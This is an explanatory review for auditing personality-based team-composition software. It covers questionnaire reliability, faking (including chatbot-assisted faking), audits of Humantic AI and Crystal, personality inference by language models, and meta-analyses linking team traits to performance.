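Recent independent figures for Belbin roles are even harder to find. Andrejczuk and colleagues, in their review of research on teams, describe one algorithm that combined skills with both MBTI and Belbin results, but its teams were made up of simulated people in a simulated business, so it provides no retest figures. With nine roles, there are also more ways for one answer to change the result. An employee whose two highest roles are a point apart can change from "coordinator" to "implementer" by answering one question differently. An auditor should therefore ask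 the vendor how often people's top role changes on retest, and treat the roles as unproven until the vendor answers.

### Traits do predict how individuals' lives go

A reliable score could still be useless if it isn't connected to anything else. The best test of whether Big Five scores are connected to anything is a replication project, done after many famous psychology findings had failed to replicate. Soto (2019), in *How Replicable Are Links Between Personality Traits and Consequential Life Outcomes?*, repeated 78 published tests of links between a trait and a life outcome. The plan was registered in advance, and each test typically included about 1,500 people. Of the 78 repeated tests, 87% found a statistically significant link in the expected direction. The effects were typically 77% as strong as the original ones, so a published correlation of 0.30 would fall to about 0.23, and the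 shared variance would fall from 9% to 5%.

This good record is evidence against dismissing all personality testing as pseudoscience. In a 2020 follow-up, Soto tested whether the links hold for different kinds of people by pairing the five traits with 83 outcomes. He found a notable link among men, women or both for 293 of these pairs, and only 33 of those links (11%) differed meaningfully between the sexes. No link ran in opposite directions for men and women. Most links also held across age and ethnic groups.

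When Soto held the other four traits constant, many of the links became much weaker, because the traits overlap. Agreeable people, for example, also tend to be conscientious and emotionally stable. This should worry designers of composition tools, because a formula that adds up several desirable traits, as the Ljubljana tool's does, may be counting much the same thing more than once.

The project has limits that its author acknowledges. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Replicability Project Bolsters Research Correlating Personality Traits and Life Outcomes*, members of online panels reported both their personality and their outcomes in one survey. Replicated effects also tended to be larger where the original study had relied on self-reports, as would be expected if a habit of giving cheerful answers produced part of the link between personality and outcomes.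 The 83 outcomes include salary, leadership and job satisfaction, but not team performance.

### How well traits predict individual job performance

In 2022, Paul Sackett and three colleagues published the most closely watched estimates for work. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents them again for practitioners. Each figure is the average correlation between a trait and overall job performance, corrected for inconsistency in the performance measures. Sackett and colleagues estimate that in one setting out of ten, the correlation is lower than the figure in brackets.

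| Trait | General questionnaire | Questionnaire about behaviour at work |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.21 (0.02) | 0.25 (0.25) |
| Extraversion | 0.11 (−0.06) | 0.21 (0.11) |
| Agreeableness | 0.10 (−0.08) | 0.19 (0.02) |
| Emotional stability | 0.09 (−0.01) | 0.23 (0.10) |
| Openness | 0.06 (−0.03) | 0.12 (0.12) |

Conscientiousness has a correlation of 0.21 with performance, which means the two share about 4% of their variance. If a manager picks two employees at random, the more conscientious one will be the better performer about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Structured interviews, in which everyone answers the same prepared questions, have an average correlation of 0.42 with performance, so the employee who scored higher would be the better performer about 64% of the time.

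An easy way to improve a questionnaire is to ask people how they behave at work instead of in general. As the right-hand column shows, this doubles the figure for emotional stability and nearly doubles those for extraversion and agreeableness. *Consequences of adding context in personality assessment* reports that the gains are largest when designers fully rewrite the questions for the setting, smaller when they just add a tag such as "at work", and smallest when only the instructions mention work. An auditor can see which of these a vendor has done by reading the questionnaire.

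These estimates are lower than those vendors quoted for years. An influential 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter had put conscientiousness at 0.31. Newer data explain some of the changes in the list of predictors, and a dispute about statistics explains others. If a company hires only very conscientious applicants, its staff will differ little in conscientiousness, and the trait will seem to matter less than it would among all applicants. Researchers call this range restriction and correct for it by raising the correlation. Sackett and colleagues noticed that earlier meta-analyses had calculated the correction from studies of applicants and also applied it to studies of existing staff. About 80% of the studies were of existing staff, nearly all of them hired without the test in question. There was little restriction to correct, so the correction inflated the results.

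Oh, Le and Roth objected that range restriction can matter among existing staff too. Sackett and colleagues agree, but only where the company hired a tenth of applicants or fewer, using a selection method that correlated above 0.70 with the test. They find it implausible that the typical study met both conditions. In their formal reply, *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, they add that they favour a correction wherever researchers have the information to make one. The argument continues, mostly over intelligence tests, where much more is at stake. Oh also co-wrote *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025).

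Other work finds similar values for personality. *Big five personality traits and performance*, a synthesis of more than 50 meta-analyses, reports correlations with job performance of 0.20 for conscientiousness, 0.14 for extraversion and −0.15 for neuroticism. Pletzer and Abrahams (2025), in *Personality and job performance*, also find that conscientiousness is the strongest predictor among the traits, and stress that its effect depends on the situation. The dispute also matters less for team composition than for hiring, because a composition tool sorts people who already work for the company. The relevant correlation is therefore the one among existing staff, without an upward correction for applicants who were not hired.

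These figures are about individuals, and a trait's effects can replicate well in individuals yet be of little use for predicting which teams will succeed. In randomly formed teams of five, team means vary less than half as much as individual scores, so a weak individual effect would produce even smaller differences between teams. A vendor who cites Soto or Sackett in support of a composition tool has given evidence for the questionnaire but not for using it to compose teams.

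### Faking when the result decides who works with whom

People can fake personality tests, and do so when they have something to gain. ITB Academic Tests' *Does faking make personality assessments useless in higher education admissions?* (2026) puts the typical inflation at 0.59 standard deviations for conscientiousness and 0.44 for extraversion. At 0.59, the average applicant appears more conscientious than 72% of people who answer with nothing at stake. The ranking of applicants changes because some inflate their answers more than others.

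Researchers have long disagreed about how much faking matters (Tett and Simonet, 2021, *Applicant Faking on Personality Tests*). One defence is that working out what an employer wants is itself a useful skill, but recent evidence favours the critics. *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low‐Stakes and High‐Stakes Employment Settings* (Loy, Christiansen and colleagues, 2025) compared how well test scores predicted performance in the two settings. Across all studies, the average correlation was 0.17 with low stakes and 0.13 with high stakes. Among matched studies, the gap was much wider, at 0.27 against 0.12. *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings* (Dunlop, Xia and Anglim, 2025) also concludes that faking lowers validity, but finds that scores keep some useful predictive power.

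When a personality test is used to form teams, the stakes are higher than in a workshop but lower than in a job application. A person's answers may lose them an interesting project, but not their job. *Strategic misrepresentation in personality testing* (Woods, 2026) reports the closest experiment to this situation. Participants took a Big Five test and then played a game in which each decided how much to contribute to a common pot that benefited the whole group. The experimenter grouped agreeable people together and less agreeable people together. Some participants knew this rule before they took the test, so they could have posed as agreeable to get generous partners. There was no sign that they did so to any substantial degree.

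In the same experiment, agreeableness had no detectable relation to how much people contributed. Yet contributions rose in both kinds of group when participants learned, before playing, that the groups were based on agreeableness. Telling people that software has matched them may change how they behave even if the match is worthless, and in a before-and-after comparison, any improvement would look like an effect of the software.

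People may be more tempted to fake their answers when a tool shows their profiles to the rest of the team. *The Effects of Partner Extraversion and Agreeableness on Trust* (Stavrova et al., 2022) found that people expected others to prefer agreeable partners and tried to seem more agreeable, but not more extraverted.

Some vendors offer a built-in faking detector. *Faking Personality Assessment*, a white paper from Hogrefe, a test publisher that has long used such methods, acknowledges their weaknesses. One method counts how often people claim improbable virtues, such as never having stolen anything. But people who really are conscientious and agreeable make such claims more often, so the detector partly flags the traits the employer wants. Adjusting scores for suspected faking doesn't meaningfully improve accuracy and sometimes reduces it. Making people choose between equally flattering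 statements works better because there is no obviously good answer, but Dunlop and colleagues warn that many preventive methods have practical or statistical drawbacks.

Careless answers are easier to catch. During his survey, Soto replaced anyone who skipped more than a tenth of the questions, took less than a third of the typical time, contradicted themselves about basic facts such as their age, or gave nearly the same answer to everything. A composition tool needs similar rules. Without them, the software will score an employee who clicks the middle option sixty times as average on all five traits and use those scores to assign them to a team.

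### Has AI help changed the answers?

An employee can now paste the questions into a chatbot and ask for the answers an ideal colleague would give. But when Dabdoub and Pool, in *Testing After ChatGPT*, compared large samples of job applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, they found practically no change in average scores on two cognitive tests and one personality test. This doesn't prove that few people use AI, because applicants who would once have exaggerated their strengths on their own may now use a chatbot to do it.

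Reported use of generative AI was low but rising. Robie, Wingate and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate generative AI use in pre-hire employment assessments*, asked 5,675 applicants in 2024. Fewer than 3% said they had used only generative AI, although up to 19% said they had used it together with tools such as search engines. The rate was higher among 3,356 applicants in 2025. Warning applicants about the consequences reduced reported use, but it may only have made them less willing to admit it.

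Early chatbots were not reliably better at faking than people. *Can ChatGPT outperform humans in faking a personality assessment while avoiding detection?* (Robie, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, each comparing ChatGPT with working adults who were told to fake (100 of each). ChatGPT did not consistently outperform the adults. But two 2024 studies that Hogrefe describes found that chatbots faked better than students. All of these tests used models that are now well out of date, so their results are a minimum for what AI can do today.

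Detection of AI-assisted survey responses is falling behind. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that existing detectors readily catch simple uses of AI, but do little better than guessing when an AI agent takes on an invented person's character and completes the whole survey. Such agents still left traces in their behaviour, and combining several of these improved detection considerably. However, the detectors tested work on written text, and a personality questionnaire consists of ticks on a scale.

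All this research concerns applicants or survey respondents, whereas staff awaiting a team have less to gain from cheating. Lowering the stakes is probably the better protection. Employers can tell employees what the scores are for, keep the profiles private, and let people object to a placement so they don't have to fake answers to avoid it.

### What to request, and when to stop

The Canadian Psychological Association's *Pre-employment Personality Assessment in Personnel Selection* advises employers to ask the provider for the reliability and validity evidence in the test manual. For a composition tool, the request should cover:

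| Document | What to check |
|---|---|
| Technical manual | Does it describe the exact version and language in use, with the number of questions and the alpha for each trait? |
| Retest data | Was the gap between tests anything like as long as the company will go on using the scores? If the tool uses types or roles, how many people changed? |
| Norms (the scores of a comparison group, which turn a 3.8 into "higher than 70% of people") | Were they employees in similar jobs, or visitors to a website? |
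| Evidence that questions work alike across groups | Do people with the same level of a trait give the same answers on average, whatever their sex, age, ethnicity or first language? |
| Rules for careless and faked answers | What does the software do with someone who fails them? |

Soto found that traits predict outcomes similarly for men and women, but this does not settle the fourth row. A badly worded question could lower every woman's assertiveness score by the same amount. The correlations among women would not change, but a tool that compares women with men would understate the women's assertiveness every time.

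The company can also run its own retest. Some of the staff answer the questionnaire again after a month, and the auditor uses the new answers to rescore the teams the tool first proposed. If those teams no longer score better than random ones, the tool was fitting noise. Rerunning the tool on the new answers and comparing the two lists of teams would be misleading, because many different sets of teams have nearly equal scores and a tiny change in the answers can lead the tool to pick a different set.

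The audit should end at this stage if the version in use has no manual or no retest data, or if the retest correlation is well below 0.70 for a trait that carries much weight in the formula, because nothing later in the process can repair the scores. A tool that assigns people by type should also fail if something like half of them change type within months, whatever the correlations on the separate scales. A tool whose questions work differently for different groups in the company's workforce should fail too, unless the vendor removes those questions and tests the rest again. Validity evidence that comes only from volunteers with nothing at stake is a lesser fault. Loy and colleagues advise employers to treat such evidence as provisional, and an auditor can do the same if the vendor is collecting data from people whose assignments depend on their answers.

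## Checking personality scores that software infers

Some software infers personality scores from a résumé, a LinkedIn profile, written messages, a recorded interview or a chat. This saves employees the 15 minutes a questionnaire takes, but the inference adds error. Most inferred scores are estimates of how people would have answered a questionnaire, so they also contain the questionnaire's errors.

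### How software gets from a résumé to a personality

Most systems learn from examples. Developers collect texts from people who have also taken a personality test, and the software finds features of the text that go with high or low scores. It then looks for those features in a new person's text. Early programs counted words in categories such as pronouns. Later ones turned whole passages into embeddings, long lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The newest use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. *From direct scoring to cue integration* traces this history and warns that more flexible methods do not guarantee valid measurement.

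A language model can also rate personality without examples, which researchers call zero-shot prompting. The user pastes in a text, describes the five traits and asks for a rating of each. Alternatively, developers can fine-tune the model by training it further on texts paired with personality test scores.

Commercial tools infer personality from more than language. Humantic AI, which sells personality predictions, reports that language counts for less than half of its estimate. Its other signals include the number of recommendations someone has given on LinkedIn, which it links to agreeableness. Crystal's *Personality API methodology* lists job titles, skills and industries that shift its DISC predictions. "Nurse" and "nanny" raise the score for steadiness (S), and "chief operating officer" raises the score for dominance (D). A hospital that used such scores to mix personalities on a ward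 would learn little, because the same job title shifts all its nurses' scores in the same direction.

An auditor should ask what scores the developers trained the software to predict. If they used self-reports, the software learned in part from some people who flatter themselves. If they used ratings from observers who watched a video, the software predicts the impression a person makes on strangers, including any prejudice those strangers had.

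### The audit of Humantic AI and Crystal

Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022), in *An external stability audit framework to test the validity of personality prediction*, tested both products without access to their code. They measured stability, which is whether small changes to the input cause only small changes to the scores. Stability is necessary for validity, because if one résumé produces two different personality profiles, at least one of them is wrong. It is not sufficient, because software that gave everyone 3 out of 5 on every trait would be stable but would not measure personality.

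The researchers first listed differences between inputs that the vendors treated as irrelevant. For example, both products let an employer compare one candidate's résumé with another's LinkedIn profile. The researchers then submitted pairs of inputs that differed, as far as possible, in only one of these ways. They recruited 94 graduate students in technical subjects at New York University, who supplied 89 résumés, 92 LinkedIn profiles and 32 Twitter accounts. The subscriptions cost about $3,000, and the tests ran from November 2020 to September 2021.

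For each trait, they calculated the rank correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores agree on the order of people. They required at least 0.90 and preferred 0.95, a standard for tests that inform decisions about individuals. This is much stricter than the 0.70 rule of thumb, and many good questionnaires would miss it if people retook them several months later. But when only the file format changes, the person hasn't changed, so any difference in scores is the software's error.

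| What changed | Crystal (4 traits) | Humantic AI (9 traits) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same résumé submitted twice in a row) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Nothing (same résumé a month later) | 1.00 | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| File format of the résumé | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| LinkedIn link added to the résumé | not tested | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| Résumé or LinkedIn profile | 0.23 to 0.53 | 0.09 to 0.39 |
| LinkedIn profile 7 to 10 months later | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.22 to 0.77 |

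Crystal gave identical scores to identical text files a month apart, yet some people's scores changed sharply between plain text and PDF. Nobody scored between 40 and 50 on steadiness, so a small change could push someone from about 30 to about 60. The researchers had scored the PDFs four months before the text files, and an update to Crystal in between could explain part of the difference.

Crystal scored résumés and LinkedIn profiles on the same day, so no such delay affected the comparison between them. The correlation for dominance was 0.23, so a company that used résumés for some employees and LinkedIn profiles for others would partly be sorting people by which type of document it used.

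Rank correlations miss errors that shift everyone's score by the same amount. If adding a link raised everyone's extraversion score by two points, the order would stay the same and the correlation would be perfect. Rhea and colleagues therefore also used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares each person's two scores to check whether one version of the input tends to produce higher scores. With Humantic AI, adding a LinkedIn link to the résumé raised the median extraversion score from 4.14 to 6.38 out of 10. A tool built to place one extravert in each team might have chosen the people who had included a link.

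The researchers found a likely reason. When a document contained both an email address and a LinkedIn link, Humantic AI connected the two permanently. A later résumé containing only that email address got the personality, name and photograph from the LinkedIn profile. One participant had listed contact details for references, and Humantic AI connected a referee's email address to the participant's profile. It also linked a pop star to a software engineer with the same name.

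The researchers also changed the score of a LinkedIn profile by submitting a linked résumé containing the words "sneaky" and "adversarial". Humantic AI's opt-out did not seem to work, because old scores stayed on the dashboard and new ones still appeared.

The audit's participants were similar to one another, which tends to lower correlations, although the staff of one company may be similar too. The researchers did not test whether any score matched the person's actual personality. Humantic AI noticed the audit after a week and offered to collaborate. The researchers declined in order to stay independent, and they could not rule out that the company changed its software afterwards.

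### What the two companies claim now

The audit describes two products as they were in 2020 and 2021, so it is not evidence about the current versions. Neither company mentions the audit when explaining its method, and Humantic AI does not seem to have replied publicly. Both products remain relevant to employers. Recruiters can still add candidates to Crystal's hiring process using profiles predicted from LinkedIn, according to ZoomInfo's *Crystal Knows Review 2026*.

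Crystal now claims about 85% accuracy, up from the 80% that Rhea and colleagues quoted. It bases the figure on "self-reported and peer-reported assessments" but doesn't say how many people were involved or what counts as accurate. The percentage also needs a baseline, because if 60% of a company's staff are C types, software that labels everyone C is 60% accurate.

In Crystal's published list of signals, "publicist" and "import/export" both add exactly 28.97 to the C score, and at least six unrelated job titles and skills have a value of exactly 1.35 for S. These matches could occur if Crystal has data on only a few people for each signal and fills gaps with a default value. An auditor should ask how many people's data each number is based on.

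Humantic AI cites a study of 120 people in which its predictions had an average correlation of 0.71 with observed behaviour across 16 factors. It does not say who observed the behaviour or whether they had seen the predictions. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the audit. If résumé scores and LinkedIn scores each correlated with behaviour at 0.71, and had nothing else in common, they would correlate with each other at about 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.50. Rhea and colleagues found correlations of 0.09 to 0.39. The software may have improved since then. If so, the company should be able to repeat the audit and publish the result.

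### How accurate are language models?

Results vary widely across recent studies, and much of the variation comes from differences in the kind of text analyzed and in whether the researchers trained the model for the task.

Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025), in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, gave two years of Facebook posts by 1,214 Italians to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They averaged the ratings from both models and compared them with a ten-question personality test. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, used transcripts of interviews with 518 American adults. They prompted one model, GPT-5 mini, and fine-tuned another, GPT-4.1 mini, twice with the same settings. The table shows the correlations with self-reports:

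| Trait | Facebook posts, prompting | Interviews, prompting | Interviews, fine-tuning (two runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.20 | −0.03 | −0.09 and −0.14 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.69 and 0.72 |
| Extraversion | 0.23 | −0.09 | 0.39 and 0.17 |
| Agreeableness | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.63 and 0.63 |
| Neuroticism | 0.13 | −0.03 | 0.42 and 0.40 |

Prompting did poorly in both studies, partly because short questionnaires produce unreliable self-reports, which any method would struggle to match. But when Marengo and colleagues corrected for this unreliability, the correlations rose only to between 0.18 and 0.31. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* also found that zero-shot models did worst and that agreement with self-reports rose as researchers customised the model.

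The strong fine-tuned results for conscientiousness and agreeableness may not carry over to a workplace. The 518 people came from five studies, of firefighters, patients with multiple sclerosis, people who had been through injury or trauma, first-year students and other adults. Interviewers asked each group different questions. If the groups differed in average conscientiousness, a model could score well just by recognising who was a firefighter. A tool that composes a team of firefighters has to tell which of them are more conscientious.

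The result for conscientiousness is also surprisingly close to the maximum. The questionnaire's alpha for this trait was 0.69, so even a perfect measure of conscientiousness would be expected to correlate with people's answers at only about 0.83 (the square root of 0.69). Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the findings may not apply equally to any single population, and that they tested the models on only one random fifth of participants. A vendor with similar figures should report the correlation within each occupation.

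The best evidence for zero-shot prompting is *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026). Participants recorded their spontaneous thoughts or kept daily video diaries, and seven commercial models scored what they said. The scores agreed with self-reports about as well as ratings by other people usually do, or better. They also predicted daily behaviour and mental health. Averaging the models' scores worked best. These results show that language can reveal a lot about personality, but a diary contains far more personal material than a résumé, which lists jobs and follows a standard format.

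The accuracy of inferred scores also depends on the purpose of the conversation. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 600 Americans chatted with GPT-4. Its scores correlated with a questionnaire at about 0.44 when the chatbot set out to assess personality, and did worst when it acted as an ordinary assistant. Existing work chats are therefore a poor source for an employer to score. The paper also describes a study in which 155 Czechs wrote four short texts, including a cover letter. Both their partners and outside raters judged their personalities more accurately than GPT-4 did.

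Newer models may do better than those in these studies, several of which are small or old. But an update is no guarantee. On the same interviews, GPT-5 mini reached 0.16 for conscientiousness, while the older GPT-4.1 mini had reached 0.25 with similar prompts in an earlier study, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*

### Same text, different prompt or model

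Language models can give different answers to the same question, so Marengo and colleagues submitted every prompt ten times. The reliability of a single answer was 0.90 to 0.98 for Gemini 1.5 Pro but only 0.64 to 0.89 for GPT-4o. Averaging ten answers raised reliability to about 0.95 or more for both models. A vendor can cheaply fix the problem this way, and an auditor should ask whether it has.

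Changing the model makes scores less consistent still. Scores from Gemini and GPT-4o for the same year of posts correlated at 0.53 for neuroticism and 0.77 or less for most other traits. If a vendor switched from one to the other, many employees would change rank even if they had written nothing new. The year of the posts mattered even more. Scores from two consecutive years correlated at 0.44 to 0.60, even after averaging the two models' scores.

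The wording of the prompt also affects the results. Di Cursi and colleagues tested five models with a short prompt and one that described each trait in detail. The detailed prompt produced fewer unusable answers, but it also made the models more likely to classify a person as having the trait. The researchers found no combination of model and prompt that was consistently reliable.

Highly reliable scores can still have low validity. In the 2025 study by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-4o mini gave practically the same conscientiousness scores in three runs, with a reliability of 1.00, but its scores correlated with people's own reports at about 0.21 at most. Agreement between models is also weak evidence of validity, because the models may share stereotypes. When Marengo and colleagues averaged both years, Gemini and GPT-4o agreed on extraversion at 0.83, yet neither correlated with self-reports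 above 0.22.

An auditor can repeat the procedure of Rhea and colleagues on any tool that accepts text. Volunteers supply their documents, and the auditor submits each one several times, changing one thing at a time:

- the file format or layout
- the source, such as a résumé or a LinkedIn profile
- links, email addresses and the names of referees
- the date, with the same file a month later and again after every software update
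- the person's name, if the tool reads it.

The auditor should check both the order of the scores and their level. Testing forty volunteers can expose a bad tool, but the sample is too small to certify one, because even a correlation of 0.90 between their scores would have a 95% interval from about 0.82 to 0.95. Finally, the volunteers should take a full questionnaire, because the other tests can't show whether the scores are related to personality.

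### Video, voices and faces

Results from transcripts do not show that software can infer personality from a face or voice. *AVI-Personality* (2026) provides recorded video interviews for training and testing such systems, but a vendor needs evidence for its own product. The vendor should report how accurate its scores are from the transcript alone and how much accuracy the video and audio add. If they add none, the company has no reason to collect them. Software that infers emotions from faces or voices at work also faces legal limits.

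An auditor can test whether the scores are stable by recording the same person giving the same answers with a different camera, background or light. Absurd inputs are also worth trying. Rhea and colleagues report that Hilke Schellmann, a journalist on their team, tested automated phone interview software and found that it gave scores for competence in English even when the candidate spoke only German or Chinese.

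### Whose scores are least accurate?

Figures on accuracy by sex, ethnicity, age or first language are scarce. Marengo and colleagues adjusted their correlations for sex and age, but this does not show whether the models were equally accurate for men and women. Rhea and colleagues compared groups, but only on the stability of scores over time. When Crystal scored LinkedIn profiles again after 8 to 10 months, one correlation for the 53 men was 0.23, while the lowest for all participants was 0.53. With groups this small, the gap justifies further testing but does not prove bias.

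Some people also provide less text for the software to analyze. In the 2025 interviews, most correlations were below 0.06 when the model was given only 100 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with up to 0.22 for 1,000. Someone who keeps a short profile, or writes little in a second language, may therefore get a nearly random score. Humantic AI returned no profile for 11 of the 32 Twitter accounts in the audit. A composition tool still has to assign those people to teams, so the auditor should ask what score it gives them.

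Mixing inferred scores with questionnaire scores creates another problem. The models that Marengo and colleagues tested rated people as less agreeable and less conscientious than those people rated themselves. If some employees take the questionnaire and the tool infers scores for the rest, the second group will look worse because of how they were scored. Job titles can also indicate a person's sex, as with "waitress", which is one of Crystal's signals.

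### How error weakens the link with performance

Suppose that a trait really does correlate with team performance at 0.20, and that an inferred score correlates with the trait at 0.30. If the score carries no other information about performance, the expected correlation between score and performance is the product of the two:

0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06

The shared variance falls from 4% to about 0.4%. The same rule applies to questionnaires, but the shared variance falls much less because a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.84 correlates with what it measures at about 0.92, the square root of 0.84. The last column shows how many teams a study would need for an 80% chance of detecting the link.

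| Score used | Correlation with the trait | Expected correlation with performance | Teams needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trait itself, without error | 1.00 | 0.20 | about 190 |
| Good questionnaire | 0.92 | 0.18 | about 230 |
| Inferred score | 0.30 | 0.06 | about 2,200 |

A company with eight teams could never tell from its own results whether a link of 0.06 existed.

Averaging the members' inferred scores does not make them track the true scores more closely. In randomly formed teams, averaging reduces the errors and the real differences between teams by the same proportion, so the team mean of the inferred scores still correlates with the true team mean at 0.30. The team minimum is less accurate, because the person with the lowest inferred score is often not the person with the lowest true score. In random teams of five, with scores that follow a bell curve, the inferred and true minimums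 correlate at only about 0.17. If the true minimum correlated with performance at 0.20, the expected correlation for the inferred minimum would be about 0.03. Minimum agreeableness, one of the best-known predictors in research on teams, is therefore one of the hardest to use with inferred scores.

A vendor may find a correlation well above 0.06, because inferred scores often carry information about things other than personality. Scores inferred from résumés can reflect experience, seniority and education, all of which may affect performance. The vendor should then show that the score still predicts performance among people with similar jobs and experience, and doesn't just repeat what the company could learn from the résumé.

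Inferring personality scores makes most sense when nobody can ask the person, as with a sales prospect who would never fill in a questionnaire. An employer forming teams from its own staff can ask them to fill one in. The 15 minutes that inference saves don't justify the loss of accuracy unless the vendor shows that its scores closely match those from a full questionnaire among similar employees.

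## Does team personality predict team performance?

A good questionnaire does not establish the second of the five claims, that teams with a certain mix of traits do better work than other teams. Researchers have been testing this claim since the 1990s. In most studies, they give every member of a few dozen teams a Big Five questionnaire and combine each team's answers into a mean or another team score. They then correlate that score with a supervisor's or instructor's rating of the team's work.

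One such study proves little, because few researchers can recruit many teams. If a trait had no link with performance, a study of 24 teams could still easily produce a correlation anywhere between −0.40 and 0.40. Peeters, van Tuijl and colleagues (2006), in *Personality and Team Performance*, therefore combined ten samples of 24 to 88 teams each:

| Trait | Teams (mean) | Team mean, observed | Team mean, corrected | Teams (variability) | Variability, observed | Variability, corrected |
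|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 497 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 332 | −0.09 | −0.12 |
| Conscientiousness | 527 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 332 | −0.17 | −0.24 |
| Extraversion | 497 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 332 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Emotional stability | 497 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 332 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Openness | 362 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 222 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

Teams did better when their members were more agreeable and conscientious on average, and when members resembled each other on those two traits. The other three traits had practically no link with performance.

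The observed figures are averages across the samples. Random error in questionnaires and ratings weakens correlations, so Peeters and colleagues raised the averages to what they would expect without it. For variability, they corrected only for error in the ratings. People usually quote the corrected figures, which suit a psychologist who wants to know how a trait and performance are related. A company has to use its questionnaire, errors included, so it should expect a figure between those in the two columns.

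A vendor also can't add the four notable results together, because a team's mean and variability on a trait partly measure the same thing. Teams with a higher mean tend to vary less, with a correlation of −0.36 for agreeableness and −0.22 for conscientiousness.

The correlations also vary widely around these averages. For mean agreeableness, Peeters and colleagues estimated that the true correlation lies between −0.02 and 0.50 in 80% of settings. A company can't tell from the average of 0.24 whether the correlation for its own teams is near zero or strong.

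### What a correlation of 0.20 is worth

The correlation of 0.20 between a team's mean conscientiousness and its performance is about as strong as the one between individual conscientiousness and job performance. It corresponds to 4% shared variance. If two teams are picked at random, the more conscientious one will do better about 56% of the time.

Defenders can reply that percentages of variance make useful effects look trivial. Suppose the value of a team's work over a year has a standard deviation of €50,000. We would expect a team whose mean conscientiousness is one standard deviation above average to produce 0.20 × €50,000 = €10,000 more than an average team. Five questionnaires cost far less than that, and the gain could recur every year. Peeters and colleagues call the effects substantial and advise employers to consider personality when selecting people for teamwork. Truity, which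 sells personality tests for teams, says personality mix matters, though it grants in the same article that there may be no single perfect mix.

The arithmetic is right, and a correlation can matter even when its square is small. But the company would gain the €10,000 only if conscientiousness causes the better performance. It would also need more conscientious people, which it can get by hiring but not by regrouping the same forty employees.

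### Strong links among employees, none among students

Half of the ten samples came from workplaces. They included manufacturing teams, aircrews, customer service teams and crews who laid underground cables and pipes. The other half were student teams. When Peeters and colleagues separated them, the corrected correlations looked like this:

| Team score | Employees | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Mean agreeableness | 0.51 (236 teams) | 0.02 (261 teams) |
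| Mean conscientiousness | 0.42 (266 teams) | 0.00 (261 teams) |
| Variability in agreeableness | −0.13 (157 teams) | −0.08 (175 teams) |
| Variability in conscientiousness | −0.21 (157 teams) | −0.22 (175 teams) |

The overall figure of 0.24 for mean agreeableness therefore describes neither group. It is an average of a very strong link and practically none. (The last row also exposes an oddity. The overall figure for variability in conscientiousness comes from the same 332 teams, so it should lie between −0.21 and −0.22, yet Peeters and colleagues report −0.24. Something nearer −0.21 is probably right.)

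Bell (2007), in *Deep-level composition variables as predictors of team performance*, similarly found that personality had negligible links to team performance in laboratory studies, but that minimum agreeableness, mean conscientiousness and mean openness strongly predicted it in field studies. So did collectivism, which means putting the group's interests first, and a preference for working in teams. *Composition considerations for fluid teams*, a later review, puts the average correlation between mean conscientiousness and team performance in Bell's analysis at 0.14, below the 0.20 that Peeters and colleagues found.

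The two meta-analyses may be consistent on openness despite their apparent disagreement. Among employees, Peeters and colleagues found a correlation of 0.19 between a team's mean openness and its performance. This estimate came from only three samples, and its 90% interval ran from −0.03 to 0.41, so the result is compatible with either a useful link or none.

Defenders of composition tools have a good explanation for why the results for employees and students differ. The employees had mostly worked together for one to four years on ongoing tasks, while the students' tasks lasted from under an hour to about 13 weeks. A disagreeable colleague does more damage over three years than over an afternoon. One very diligent student can also rescue a short project, especially if all the members study the same subject, whereas an aircrew can't rely on one person to do everyone's job. If this is right,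 the student results are irrelevant to employers, and 0.51 and 0.42 are the figures to use.

Peeters and colleagues suggest much of this themselves, but their data can't confirm it. The student and employee teams differed in their tasks, how long the tasks lasted and how long members had known each other, so nobody can tell which difference matters. There are also several less favorable explanations for the strong workplace results.

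Supervisors may rate a team of agreeable people higher than its work deserves, because such people are pleasant to supervise. The supervisors of the cable and pipe crews worked closely with the people they rated. In one of the student samples, by contrast, teams built bridges out of newspaper. An independent rater scored each bridge's length, width, height and strength, which left little room for a team's likability to affect its score.

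Reverse causation is a bigger worry. Members of the existing teams in the workplace studies described themselves when they already knew how their team was doing, and success may have improved their opinion of their own reliability and good nature. Cooperative members may also leave bad teams, which lowers those teams' mean scores. The same problem affects Halfhill, Nielsen and colleagues' study of conscientiousness and agreeableness in 47 existing military teams. Laboratory studies can largely avoid it by giving people the questionnaire before their team is formed.

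There are also very few workplace studies. The figure of 0.51 comes from four samples covering 236 teams, and 161 of those teams are in two samples from studies led by G. A. Neuman. If those two workplaces were unusual, the result would be too. Peeters and colleagues warn that the small number of samples makes their estimates less certain, particularly when they divide the teams into groups.

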